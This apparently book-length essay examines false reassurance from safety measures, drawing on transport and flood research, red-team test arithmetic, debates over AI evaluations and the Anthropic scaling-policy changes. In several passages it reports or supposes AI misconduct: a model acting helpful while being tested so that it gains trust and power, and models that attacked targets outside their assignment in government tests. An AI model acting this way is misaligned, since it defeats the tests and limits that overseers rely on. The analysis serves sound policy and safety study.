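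Researchers have studied risk compensation for decades, mainly in transport. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts some of the classic claims. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to seat-belt rules by driving more aggressively, which offset at least part of the protection. In 1982, Gerald Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk, so they take more chances when a safety device brings them below it. *Alignment Backfire* also cites a 2004 paper that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

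If Wilde were right, no safety device would have any lasting effect. People who believed that a device halved their risk would double their exposure, and if the device turned out to be useless, harm would double too. Later evidence is mostly against such a strong effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states before and after they made seat belts compulsory. The laws reduced traffic deaths, with no significant sign that they made drivers more careless.

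The evidence on bicycle helmets is similar. A systematic review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) covered 23 studies of whether cyclists with helmets take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and only two supported it, both from the same research group. In many studies, cyclists with helmets rode more safely than those without. Cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets, so these results don't prove that helmets make cyclists more careful, but they are hard to reconcile with a large increase in recklessness.

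One small experiment is closer to the case of a useless measure. Tim Gamble and Ian Walker (2016) asked 80 adults to play a computer game in which they earned more by inflating a balloon further but lost the money if it burst. Half wore a bicycle helmet and half a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye-tracking device. The helmet gave no protection against losing the money, yet those wearing one took more risks. This suggests that feeling safe can affect a decision even when the safety device is irrelevant to it. But this is a single laboratory result, and studies of actual cycling mostly conflict with it.

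During the COVID-19 pandemic, some officials worried that masks would make people careless about keeping their distance. Youpei Yan and colleagues (2021) used location data from mobile devices to compare American states that introduced mask mandates at different times. People under a mandate spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited some businesses more often, especially restaurants. But in a field experiment with 300 people in Berlin, Gyula Seres and colleagues (2021) found that people stood further away from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one.

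These two results are compatible. The American study measured how often people went out, while the German one measured how close they stood to a stranger, whose mask may have suggested that the stranger wanted space. A mandate can also affect behaviour differently from the sight of a mask, because it signals that the government considers going out acceptable. Neither study measured whether the change in behaviour caused infections. If masks work even moderately well, an extra half hour a day outside the home is unlikely to cancel their benefit, but if they had been useless, that time would have increased the risk of infection with nothing to offset it.

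### Building behind levees

Flood defences seem to have a larger effect on behaviour. Geographers have long argued that a levee encourages people to build on land that would otherwise flood often. The levee keeps them dry for years, but when an exceptional flood comes over the top, it hits more houses than it would have without the levee.

Md Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where areas with different levels of flood protection have existed side by side since the 1960s. They found that protection had affected where people settled, and that death rates in the 2017 floods were lower in the less protected areas. People who expect regular floods may be better prepared. But the areas also differ in other ways, and the embankments weren't placed at random, so the comparison can't establish how much of the difference the protection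 caused.

In the exposure model, a levee has an effectiveness close to 1 in ordinary years and close to 0 in the exceptional one. If its presence doubles the number of houses, damage in ordinary years hardly changes, but the exceptional flood does twice as much damage. The levee may still be worth having because it has prevented many smaller floods. However, its good record also encourages the building that makes the exceptional flood so destructive. Residents' trust in a levee that has worked for thirty years is understandable, but that record gives little information about how it would perform in a flood larger than any in that period.

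People also can't always reduce their risk quickly when they learn that a safety measure is inadequate. A driver who learns that a seat belt is faulty can slow down at once, but a town that learns its levee is too low can't move before the next storm. Companies and public services that depend on an AI system are more like the town, because they would struggle to stop using it quickly.

### What a clean test result proves

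Safety tests are the most likely source of false reassurance about AI, because people outside a developer have little other evidence. A test can show that a problem exists, but when it finds nothing, either there is no problem or the test couldn't detect it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), not identifying any risks does not imply that the risks are low, especially when the testers had limited access or resources.

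How much a clean result should change anyone's mind is partly a matter of arithmetic, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out. Suppose a model either gives harmful answers at some rate p or is twice as safe and gives them at half that rate. A tester tries n prompts and gets no harmful answers. This result multiplies the odds that the model is the more dangerous kind by:

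[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the tester initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, a clean run has the following effect.

| Harmful answers from the more dangerous model | Chance, after a clean run, that the model is the more dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% |

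A clean test result is good evidence that a model has no common faults, but almost no evidence that it has no rare ones. Rare faults still matter when a model has many users. If people make ten million requests of the relevant kind, a model that fails on one in 100,000 of them will fail about a hundred times.

Kaur defends safety tests against critics who call them close to worthless, and thinks testers should state which claims a result supports. Larger tests help only up to a point. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds of the more dangerous possibility if that possibility implies a failure rate below about 1 in 70,000. It is more useful to make the test better at drawing out harmful answers. If a method draws a harmful answer from 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of safe ones, a single failed attempt to draw one provides as much evidence of safety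 as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts aimed at a fault that occurs once in a thousand.

These calculations assume that the test looks for the right harm. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that developers choose a benchmark's list of harms in advance, so even a thorough search by an attacker working within that list cannot find a harm that isn't on it. Gaikwad found that a current open-weight model, when given non-English prompts, produced harms that English benchmarks missed, so such a model could get a perfect score on an English benchmark.

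The test may also measure the wrong thing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise assessments that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. One of their examples tells the model it is babysitting and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something potentially lethal. An agent built on the same model works from a long stream of emails, files and messages, has to notice for itself that a decision is dangerous, and can act by running code. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think the model's answers are unlikely to predict the agent's behaviour, although they describe their evidence as preliminary. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual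 shortcomings across the field.

A model that recognises a test is even harder to evaluate, since it can behave well until the test is over. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for an AI system that wanted power might be to act as helpful, honest and harmless as possible. People would then put it in charge of more and more until it no longer needed their trust. A safe model would produce the same clean record, so people couldn't use the record to tell the two apart. But they would keep giving the model more control because of that record, which would leave them more exposed if it were unsafe.

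Developers and their assessors also have reasons to prefer tests that look convincing. Redwood Research warns that assessors who must persuade a particular audience will focus on what they can justify to that audience, and that companies will then optimise for the same thing. A company under pressure from regulators or its own staff may choose the measure that satisfies them most easily, even if another would reduce risk more.

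### Do labels change what people do?

False reassurance requires people to notice a measure, believe in it and act differently. Experiments on AI labels have mostly studied belief, with mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) also reviews earlier studies, including some in which labels had no effect. It raises the possibility that a label may increase trust in a system that doesn't seem very trustworthy, but add nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough.

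Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them to judge three scenarios involving cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change those judgments, but it did lead people to rate the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

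Warnings seem to change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. Participants saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe labels. The label that disclosed only that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. Labels that disclosed that it was sycophantic, or how this could affect users, lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But they did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

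If opinions and behaviour are only loosely connected, a misleading safety label may raise trust without making people much more reckless. But then a developer also can't rely on a caveat to undo the effect of a reassuring test result, since readers may accept the caveat and still behave as before.

None of these experiments measured x. They asked ordinary users about trust or measured how much a system influenced them, but did not test whether a safety result led anyone to drop another precaution. The most important responses are those of the executives who decide when to release a model and the officials who decide whether to allow it. An experiment could give them the same model report with and without an uninformative clean test and ask how soon they would approve the release.

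### Where to expect the effect

The differences between the transport studies and the flood studies help predict when x will be large. A helmeted cyclist gains little by riding faster, rides mostly out of habit, and will be the one hurt in a crash. A landowner behind a levee can make a lot of money by building, decides deliberately with the levee in mind, and may have sold the houses before a flood comes. AI developers resemble the landowner because they gain a great deal from deploying earlier, they consult safety results before deciding when to deploy, and other people bear much of the harm.

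For AI, written policy can also determine the response. The company policies that Mengesha examined commit developers to hold a model back if it lacks the required safeguards. Under such a policy, a test result that wrongly clears a model leads directly to its release, whether or not anybody feels reassured. If the developer would have waited without the test, the false result adds all the exposure that follows from the release, but it adds none if the developer would have released the model anyway.

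The tests that can prevent the most harm are therefore also the ones whose errors matter most. A test that can't delay a release has little effect, whether its result is right or wrong. This makes the reply from competition less comforting, because if developers would deploy regardless of the results, a good test won't stop them any more than a bad one can mislead them.

The helmet and seat-belt research is a good reason to doubt that people automatically cancel out every safety gain, and the levee research is a reason to worry about large, lasting commitments made under protection that fails only in extreme conditions. But none of the studies outside AI is a sound basis for estimating how large the effect would be when a company chooses a release date. The damage from a mistaken belief will also depend on how long the belief lasts.

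Even when developers can't improve a test, they can reduce the added exposure by limiting a release to what the result supports. A clean run on 520 prompts might justify opening a chatbot to a few thousand users, whose use would soon reveal any fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations. It would not justify giving the same model unsupervised control of a company's servers.

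## Crowding out of alternatives

Crowding out occurs when one measure makes people less likely to adopt or support another. For example, a developer acts sensibly when it limits a release to what its tests support, but a legislator who hears about the tests may conclude that no law is needed.

Crowding out differs from opportunity cost, which concerns a measure's own budget. If a foundation pays for an evaluation of an AI model with money it would otherwise have given to a campaign for a new law, the lost campaigning is an opportunity cost. If the evaluation leads a senator to abandon a bill, that is crowding out, and it could happen even if the evaluation were free.

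The loss depends on how much the measure changes other people's decisions. Let p₀ be the chance that they adopt the alternative if the measure doesn't exist, p₁ the chance if it does, and B the harm the alternative would avert. Then:

loss from crowding out = (p₀ − p₁) × B

Suppose a law would avert 100 units of harm, and evaluations cut its chance of passing from 30 per cent (p₀) to 25 per cent (p₁). The expected loss is 5 units, so the evaluations are worth having only if they avert more than 5 units themselves. If they collapse, that loss remains. Evaluations can also make the law more likely to pass. If they raise its chance to 35 per cent, they are worth 5 units even if they never prevent any harm directly.

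### The case against evaluations

In the 2026 LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argues that outside evaluation of AI models does harm. The adviser criticises organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test new models before release and publish their findings. In the adviser's view, this work should get no further investment and should perhaps stop altogether.

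Part of the argument is that evaluations have collapsed. Apollo's published account of how it expects its work to reduce risk assumes that regulations require independent outside audits, and action when an evaluation finds something worrying. The adviser replies that no such regulation exists, so there is no authority for evaluators to report to. The adviser considers evaluators' work "not worth much" until governments ban dangerous capabilities.

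Showing that evaluations are useless would not show that they are harmful. The main claim of harm is that they "crowd out effort at passing such regulations", which mixes two kinds of loss. Someone who takes a job at METR can't spend the same hours campaigning, which is an opportunity cost for the movement. If politicians lost interest in a law because evaluators were already at work, that would be crowding out. The adviser gives no example of either. The adviser also observes that evaluators seldom mention extinction, so they suit employees and funders who worry about it but don't want to say so in public. Such people would probably not have become campaigners, which weakens the case for the first kind of loss.

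The adviser also argues that companies should have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction. The adviser says evaluators reverse this burden by letting companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. A reader who replied to the post pointed out that in common-law countries the burden is already on the public, since companies may do whatever legislators haven't regulated. Evaluators didn't create that arrangement, but they could make it harder to change if officials came to treat a clean test as proof of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls evaluations valuable tools but warns against relying on them as the main way of making AI safe.

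Critics also say that evaluators are less independent than they look. Companies control access to their models and set the confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive told 80,000 Hours that nothing METR had done up to then amounted to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements kept it from warning anyone. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs describe companies as key players in designing and marketing evaluations, and argue that using evaluations as a governance tool is shifting power in AI policymaking.

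The adviser fears that people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. Another reader added that an evaluator who truthfully says a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may leave listeners more complacent than before, and that they may later wish someone had pushed them harder. Evaluations could therefore crowd out a law even if every published result were correct.

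The post infers a lack of independence from the number of people who have worked for both evaluators and AI companies. This is weaker evidence than the evaluators' dependence on companies for access. As one reply says, financial regulators also recruit from the banks, because few other people understand the subject.

### Whether anyone acts on the results

The adviser knows of no model that a company blocked, delayed or restricted before deployment because of an outside evaluation. Events in 2026 mostly support this, if outside tests are counted separately from a company's own.

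Developers did hold models back that year. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (September 2026) relayed a WSJ report that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. OpenAI's slowdown after the Hugging Face attack also resulted from one of its own evaluations, and METR investigated only afterwards.

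The best-known outside result of the autumn was published too late to stop a release. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of an earlier Astra model. With OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, by tampering with software that others would install. The institute published this result on 28 September, but OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (AFP, September 2026). The institute's work may still have led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before the release, which would count as a constraint.

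These cases weaken the claim that evaluations are worthless without a law. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to. An evaluation is useful only if someone who receives the result is able and willing to act on it, and that can be the developer. But a developer with no legal obligation to act can also decline to, and an outside evaluator can do nothing about it.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* lists the "normalization of inaction" among four dangers to the role of evaluations in AI policy. If alarming results keep appearing and nothing happens, officials may get used to ignoring them. A later result that should lead to a law would then have less effect than if it had come first.

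### What evaluators offer legislators

Several readers told the adviser that regulations do exist, naming the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and laws in Texas and South Korea. One added that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires outside evaluations of systemic risks. That requirement largely meets Apollo's assumption about audits, but the rules give less support to its assumption about action. Anthropic (2026) describes the Californian, New York and European rules as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which is weaker than requiring them to withhold a model that fails an outside test.

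Other readers thought evaluators make strong laws easier to pass. A legislature can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. It could set up a regulator with broad authority to work out the details, but that takes more political will. If trained evaluators and working methods already exist, the law only has to make companies use them. One reader compared this to American drug regulation. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. Public anger over a drug disaster helped the law pass, but so did the earlier, weaker rules.

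The same reader said evaluators had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed, but gave no example. Each side has a plausible mechanism, but neither has shown how often it operates. Legislative records could help. If a bill's sponsors cite evaluators' findings as a reason to act, p₁ is probably higher than p₀, and if opponents cite the evaluators' existence as a reason to wait, p₁ may be lower.

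### A promise to pause

Companies' voluntary promises could also make a law seem unnecessary, and one of the most prominent lapsed in February 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first policy of its kind from any company. It set out the safeguards the company would need once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

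Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment, though Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding protections against foreign governments stealing its models are now among the recommendations. The old policy set a high standard that Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match it, while the new one sets a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals.

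Anthropic explains that it had expected tests to show when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have been released. Anthropic also says that the political climate turned against regulation and that it could not meet some of the higher standards alone. RAND describes its own top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

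Competition was another reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

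The promise to pause therefore depended on at least two scenario assumptions, both of which failed: that tests would give a clear answer, and that rivals or governments would have followed by the time the safeguards became costly. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. An "escape clause" in a footnote had also let the company relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, at first only in an extreme emergency and later more broadly.

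Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he admits that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. Whether the promise crowded out a law depends more on that impression than on these caveats, because people who believed Anthropic would stop voluntarily had less reason to demand a law requiring it to.

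### Promises and the laws that followed

Evidence that such promises delayed legislation is hard to find, and some evidence suggests they served as a model for it. Anthropic says it hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform AI laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had done so. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, whose requirements the code of practice spells out. Anthropic says only that the principles behind the frameworks helped to inform such rules.

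A promise that becomes a model for law can still limit what the law requires. The new rules require frameworks much like those leading companies were already writing. Without that example, legislators might have chosen licences or fixed limits on what a model may do, or they might have passed nothing. The rules also didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The company meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and remains free to change its voluntary policy. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

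Anthropic says that discussion of AI safety has yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level, and attributes this to a shift in priorities towards competitiveness and growth. The company's promises may have made Congress feel less urgency, but the shift in priorities could explain the delay on its own.

Ending the promise might even help the case for a law, since nobody can now assume that Anthropic will stop alone. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a much stronger signal and could have prompted others to act. They think a report of unacceptable risk will not get the same reaction while the company keeps deploying its models. They say Anthropic should, by its own logic, be campaigning harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

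### Experiments on competing policies

Research on environmental regulation has directly tested whether a modest measure reduces support for a stronger one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programmes, in which companies agree to limit their own pollution or other environmental damage. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

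If the same holds for AI, one company's safety policy will do little to satisfy the public, while a common policy across the industry could greatly reduce the pressure on legislators to act. Good policies become more useful as they spread from company to company, but their spread may also make them more likely to take the place of law.

Companies may intend this. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, presents a mathematical model in which a firm facing a public regulator regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, and activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. Without a regulator, the ability to regulate itself leaves the firm worse off, and activists continue a boycott in the hope that it will do so. Anthropic's stated aim was to inspire laws, but a company hoping to prevent them might publish much the same policy.

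Crowding out does not necessarily make the public worse off. As *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes, self-regulation can take fewer resources to arrange than a law. But the benefits of self-regulation may be smaller, and they depend on firms making a real effort.

The most detailed results come from David Hagmann and his colleagues, whose work Carnegie Mellon University summarised. They studied a carbon tax, which is effective but costs consumers money, and a "nudge" that signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. The nudge costs people almost nothing but achieves much less. Participants imagined deciding which policies to carry out. In some experiments, one group could only accept or reject the tax, while the other could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied. Some participants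 considered expanding social security and a nudge to save for retirement.

| Participants and choice | Support for the costly policy, alone or considered first | Support with the nudge available or considered first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, carbon tax with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 people, carbon tax with its costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
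| About 400 people, the same tax with a retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| About 400 people, carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| About 400 people, social security | 59% | 41% |
| 321 public policy graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 public policy graduates, social security | 64% | 54% |
| 379 people, carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

Individually, four of these differences could be due to chance: the second and third rows, the graduates' view of social security, and the last row. But they are all in the same direction, and the environmental experiments together show a clear effect. Expertise gave no obvious protection, as more than half of the graduates had held a job in which they influenced policy.

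A limited budget can't explain the results, because nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. A general dislike of adopting two policies at once doesn't fit them either. A nudge reduced support for the carbon tax only when both addressed the same problem; a retirement nudge had no effect. Considering the tax first also didn't reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at around 86 per cent.

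People also overestimated the nudge, rating it about as effective as the tax in the first experiment. When Hagmann's team later told one group how little the nudge would achieve, 72 per cent of them supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who considered the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Pointing out that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support for the tax just as much.

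These decisions were hypothetical, and a drop in support does not necessarily make a law less likely to pass. Support among the graduates fell from 76 to 59 per cent, so most of them still favoured the tax. In the general sample it fell from 61 to 43 per cent, which turned a majority into a minority. A safety measure is therefore most likely to crowd out a law when the vote is close.

### Carbon removal that may never come

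Sometimes the expectation of a measure is enough to crowd out alternatives. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon underground. Models of how the world might limit warming rely on very large amounts of it later this century, which is partly why they allow slower cuts in emissions now. If the removal fails, it will be too late to make those earlier cuts.

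Climate researchers call this mitigation deterrence. An estimate from 2020 puts the plausible worst case for the years up to 2100 as follows.

| What happens | Extra carbon in the air (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Planned removal replaces emission cuts and then fails | 50–229 |
| Attempts at removal cause emissions of their own | 25–134 |
| People forgo further cuts because they expect removal later | 182–297 |
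| All of these together | 371–545 |

The range for the total is narrower than the separate ranges suggest because the more removal governments plan, the fewer emissions cuts are left for people to forgo. Some of the total is a side effect of the removal itself, such as emissions from clearing land to grow the plants, and the rest is crowding out. For comparison, the world could emit only another 80 to 176 billion tonnes from 2020 to keep warming to 1.5 °C. The extra carbon could add as much as 1.4 °C to warming.

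Nobody has observed these losses. The estimate assumes that 70 per cent of planned removal replaces emission cuts, a figure based on comparisons between models. Its worst case also assumes that none of this removal happens. It counts nearly every emission cut that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide as forgone, because future removal might look cheaper. It leaves out the possibility that the prospect of removal makes the goal seem achievable and so encourages people to cut emissions. The figures therefore show how much the promise of removal could displace, and real losses may be much smaller.

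Several people may count the same carbon removal as a reason not to cut their own emissions, so the cuts they forgo can exceed the removal. Suppose volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit another 100 tonnes. A single AI evaluation could have the same effect. A developer might cite it to justify cutting back its own checks, a customer to justify skipping a trial, and a legislator to justify abandoning a bill.

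### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two things substitutes if having one makes people want less of the other, and complements if it makes them want more. Evaluations and laws are complements in operation. Enforcing a law against dangerous models requires finding out which models are dangerous, and a test achieves more when the law obliges somebody to act on the result. The adviser's claim that evaluations are worthless without laws relies on this complementarity. The claim that evaluations crowd out laws treats the two as substitutes in politics, where having evaluations makes people want laws less.

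Both claims could be true. Hagmann says many people view nudges as substitutes for a carbon tax "instead of the complements they were always intended to be". The experiments suggest this is likely when the weaker measure addresses the same problem as the stronger one, people overrate the weaker measure, and the stronger one would burden them. Outside evaluation of AI meets the first condition, and a law that slows a profitable industry meets the last. It is less clear whether legislators overrate evaluations.

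A weak measure is more likely to help a strong one if it produces something the strong one needs, such as testing methods, trained staff or a draft that legislators can adapt. If no stronger measure is likely, a weak one also does little damage, so an organisation that wants much stricter rules loses little by endorsing a modest bill such as SB 53. Such a law might later make legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, or it might get them used to regulating AI. The evidence doesn't show which is more common.

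Stating a measure's limits has little downside, since it restored support for the carbon tax without turning people against the nudge. The AI Security Institute already says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe. This disclaimer corrects an inflated view of the tests but leaves out what else is necessary. An evaluator could also state which decisions the results can't support and what a law would have to require.

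## How long a worthless measure stays in place

An evaluator's statement about what a test can't show is accurate when it is written, but one of the test's assumptions may fail later. The test will look the same, so people may go on relying on it. The detection lag is the time from a measure's failure until someone notices and acts on it. It can be longer for a collapse than for a reversal, because people are more likely to complain about harm than about losing protection they haven't needed yet.

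A worthless measure is likely to stay in place longest if it is used only in emergencies. For example, a company may have a plan for shutting down an AI system that escapes its control. Until a system escapes, a plan that would fail has the same record as one that would work. Failures are easier to notice in measures that are used every day. If a filter that blocks requests for malicious software stops working, some users will get the software that day, and the developer has a good chance of finding out.

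There are exceptions in both directions. When a licensing law slowly concentrates an industry, nobody can say when the harm began. Mengesha's example is psychological harm that emerges gradually in vulnerable groups, where each case can look like a private misfortune. But some collapses are public. Anthropic ended its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, and evaluators can see when every leading model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark. How long a failure goes unnoticed depends less on whether it is a collapse or a reversal than on whether it leaves evidence and whether anybody is looking for it.

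### What engineers call a dangerous failure

Engineers who design emergency systems for oil platforms and chemical plants have dealt with silent failure for decades. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems, such as the sensors and valves that cut off the flow of gas when the pressure gets too high. The standard classes a failure as dangerous if it would stop the system from acting in an emergency, even if no emergency has happened. If a failure makes the system shut the plant down when there is no emergency, the standard classes it as safe.

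These odd-sounding labels partly reflect how easily each kind of failure is detected. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) explain in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook written for the Norwegian oil industry, that safe failures are usually noticed at once, while dangerous ones stay "dormant" until a test or a real emergency. They also recognize that safe failures have drawbacks. A needless shutdown interrupts production, the operator may have to burn off gas, and restarting the plant has hazards of its own.

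The engineers rank these failures in almost the opposite order from the no-harm test. A valve that will no longer close would pass that test because it harms nobody today, but a valve that closes at the wrong moment would fail it. The comparison with AI policy has limits, since a reversal there could be far worse than an interruption to production.

The standard also separates dangerous failures that come to light by themselves from those that don't. Automatic self-tests find some, and an attentive operator may spot others. The rest are found only in a scheduled test or in an emergency, when Hauge and colleagues remark that it is too late.

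### The share of time without protection

How long people go unprotected depends on how often the measure fails and how often someone checks it. Suppose its assumptions fail at an average rate of λ a year, and the checks come every T years. The chance that the measure still works t years after a check is e^(−λt). The average of that chance over the whole interval is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), so the average share of time without protection is:

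1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on industrial safety systems, derive this kind of average for any pattern of failures. When λT is small, the result is close to λT/2, because the chance of a failure between two checks is about λT and a failure comes, on average, halfway through the interval, leaving the measure not working for the other half.

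The table uses an invented failure rate of 0.3 a year, or one failure every three years and four months on average.

| Time between checks | Share of time unprotected | Approximation, λT/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 year | 13.6% | 15% |
| 2 years | 24.8% | 30% |
| 5 years | 48.2% | 75% |

When a check done every two years finds a failure, the measure has already been useless for about 13 months on average. Anyone who relied on it during that time, for instance to approve a release, has to review those decisions.

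These figures assume that failures occur at random and at a constant rate, that every check finds any failure present, and that repairs are immediate and leave the measure as good as new. Even in industry, these conditions are often only roughly true. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, uses the λT/2 formula only where repairs are quick compared with the interval between tests and emergencies occur no more than about once a year.

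Slow replacement can cancel the benefit of frequent checks. Suppose officials check a rule every three months but take a year to replace it after finding that it has failed, and the failed rule gives no protection in the meantime. The share of time without protection is then about 25 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent if they replaced the rule immediately. That is no better than checking every two years and replacing a failed rule at once. Many AI measures probably have this problem, since an expert can often see that a rule is out of date long before a legislature changes it.

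Checks that miss some kinds of failure are an even bigger problem. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden failure "overly optimistic for many applications". If the quarterly checks can detect only 70 per cent of failures and nobody redesigns the measure for ten years, the undetectable failures accumulate and leave people unprotected for about 36 per cent of the decade. More frequent checks would hardly help, because failures the checks can't find cause almost all of that unprotected time.

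Hauge and colleagues illustrate such a failure with a valve that closes in every test but is too weak to close against the pressure of a real emergency. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested poses the same sort of problem.

Backup measures help less if they share an assumption. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a system with three identical sensors that works as long as any two of them do. Only a tenth of sensor failures have a cause that disables all three at once, but these shared failures account for about 87 per cent of the time the system is unprotected. Similarly, an audit, a company policy and a reporting law may provide closer to one layer of protection than three if they all depend on the same evaluation to detect a dangerous ability.

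Nobody knows λ for any AI safety measure, and there is reason to distrust low guesses. Hauge and colleagues report that equipment makers often claim failure rates a tenth or less of those seen in operation. One cause is that the makers leave out failures they don't consider their responsibility, such as those caused by bad installation or maintenance mistakes. The designer of an AI safety measure could easily do the same by counting only faults in the measure itself and not changes in the world around it.

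### Training compute as a legal threshold

Several AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide which models need the strictest oversight. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The United States has no equivalent federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

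The scenario assumes that training compute tracks capability. For years it did so fairly well, because developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, both of which take more compute.

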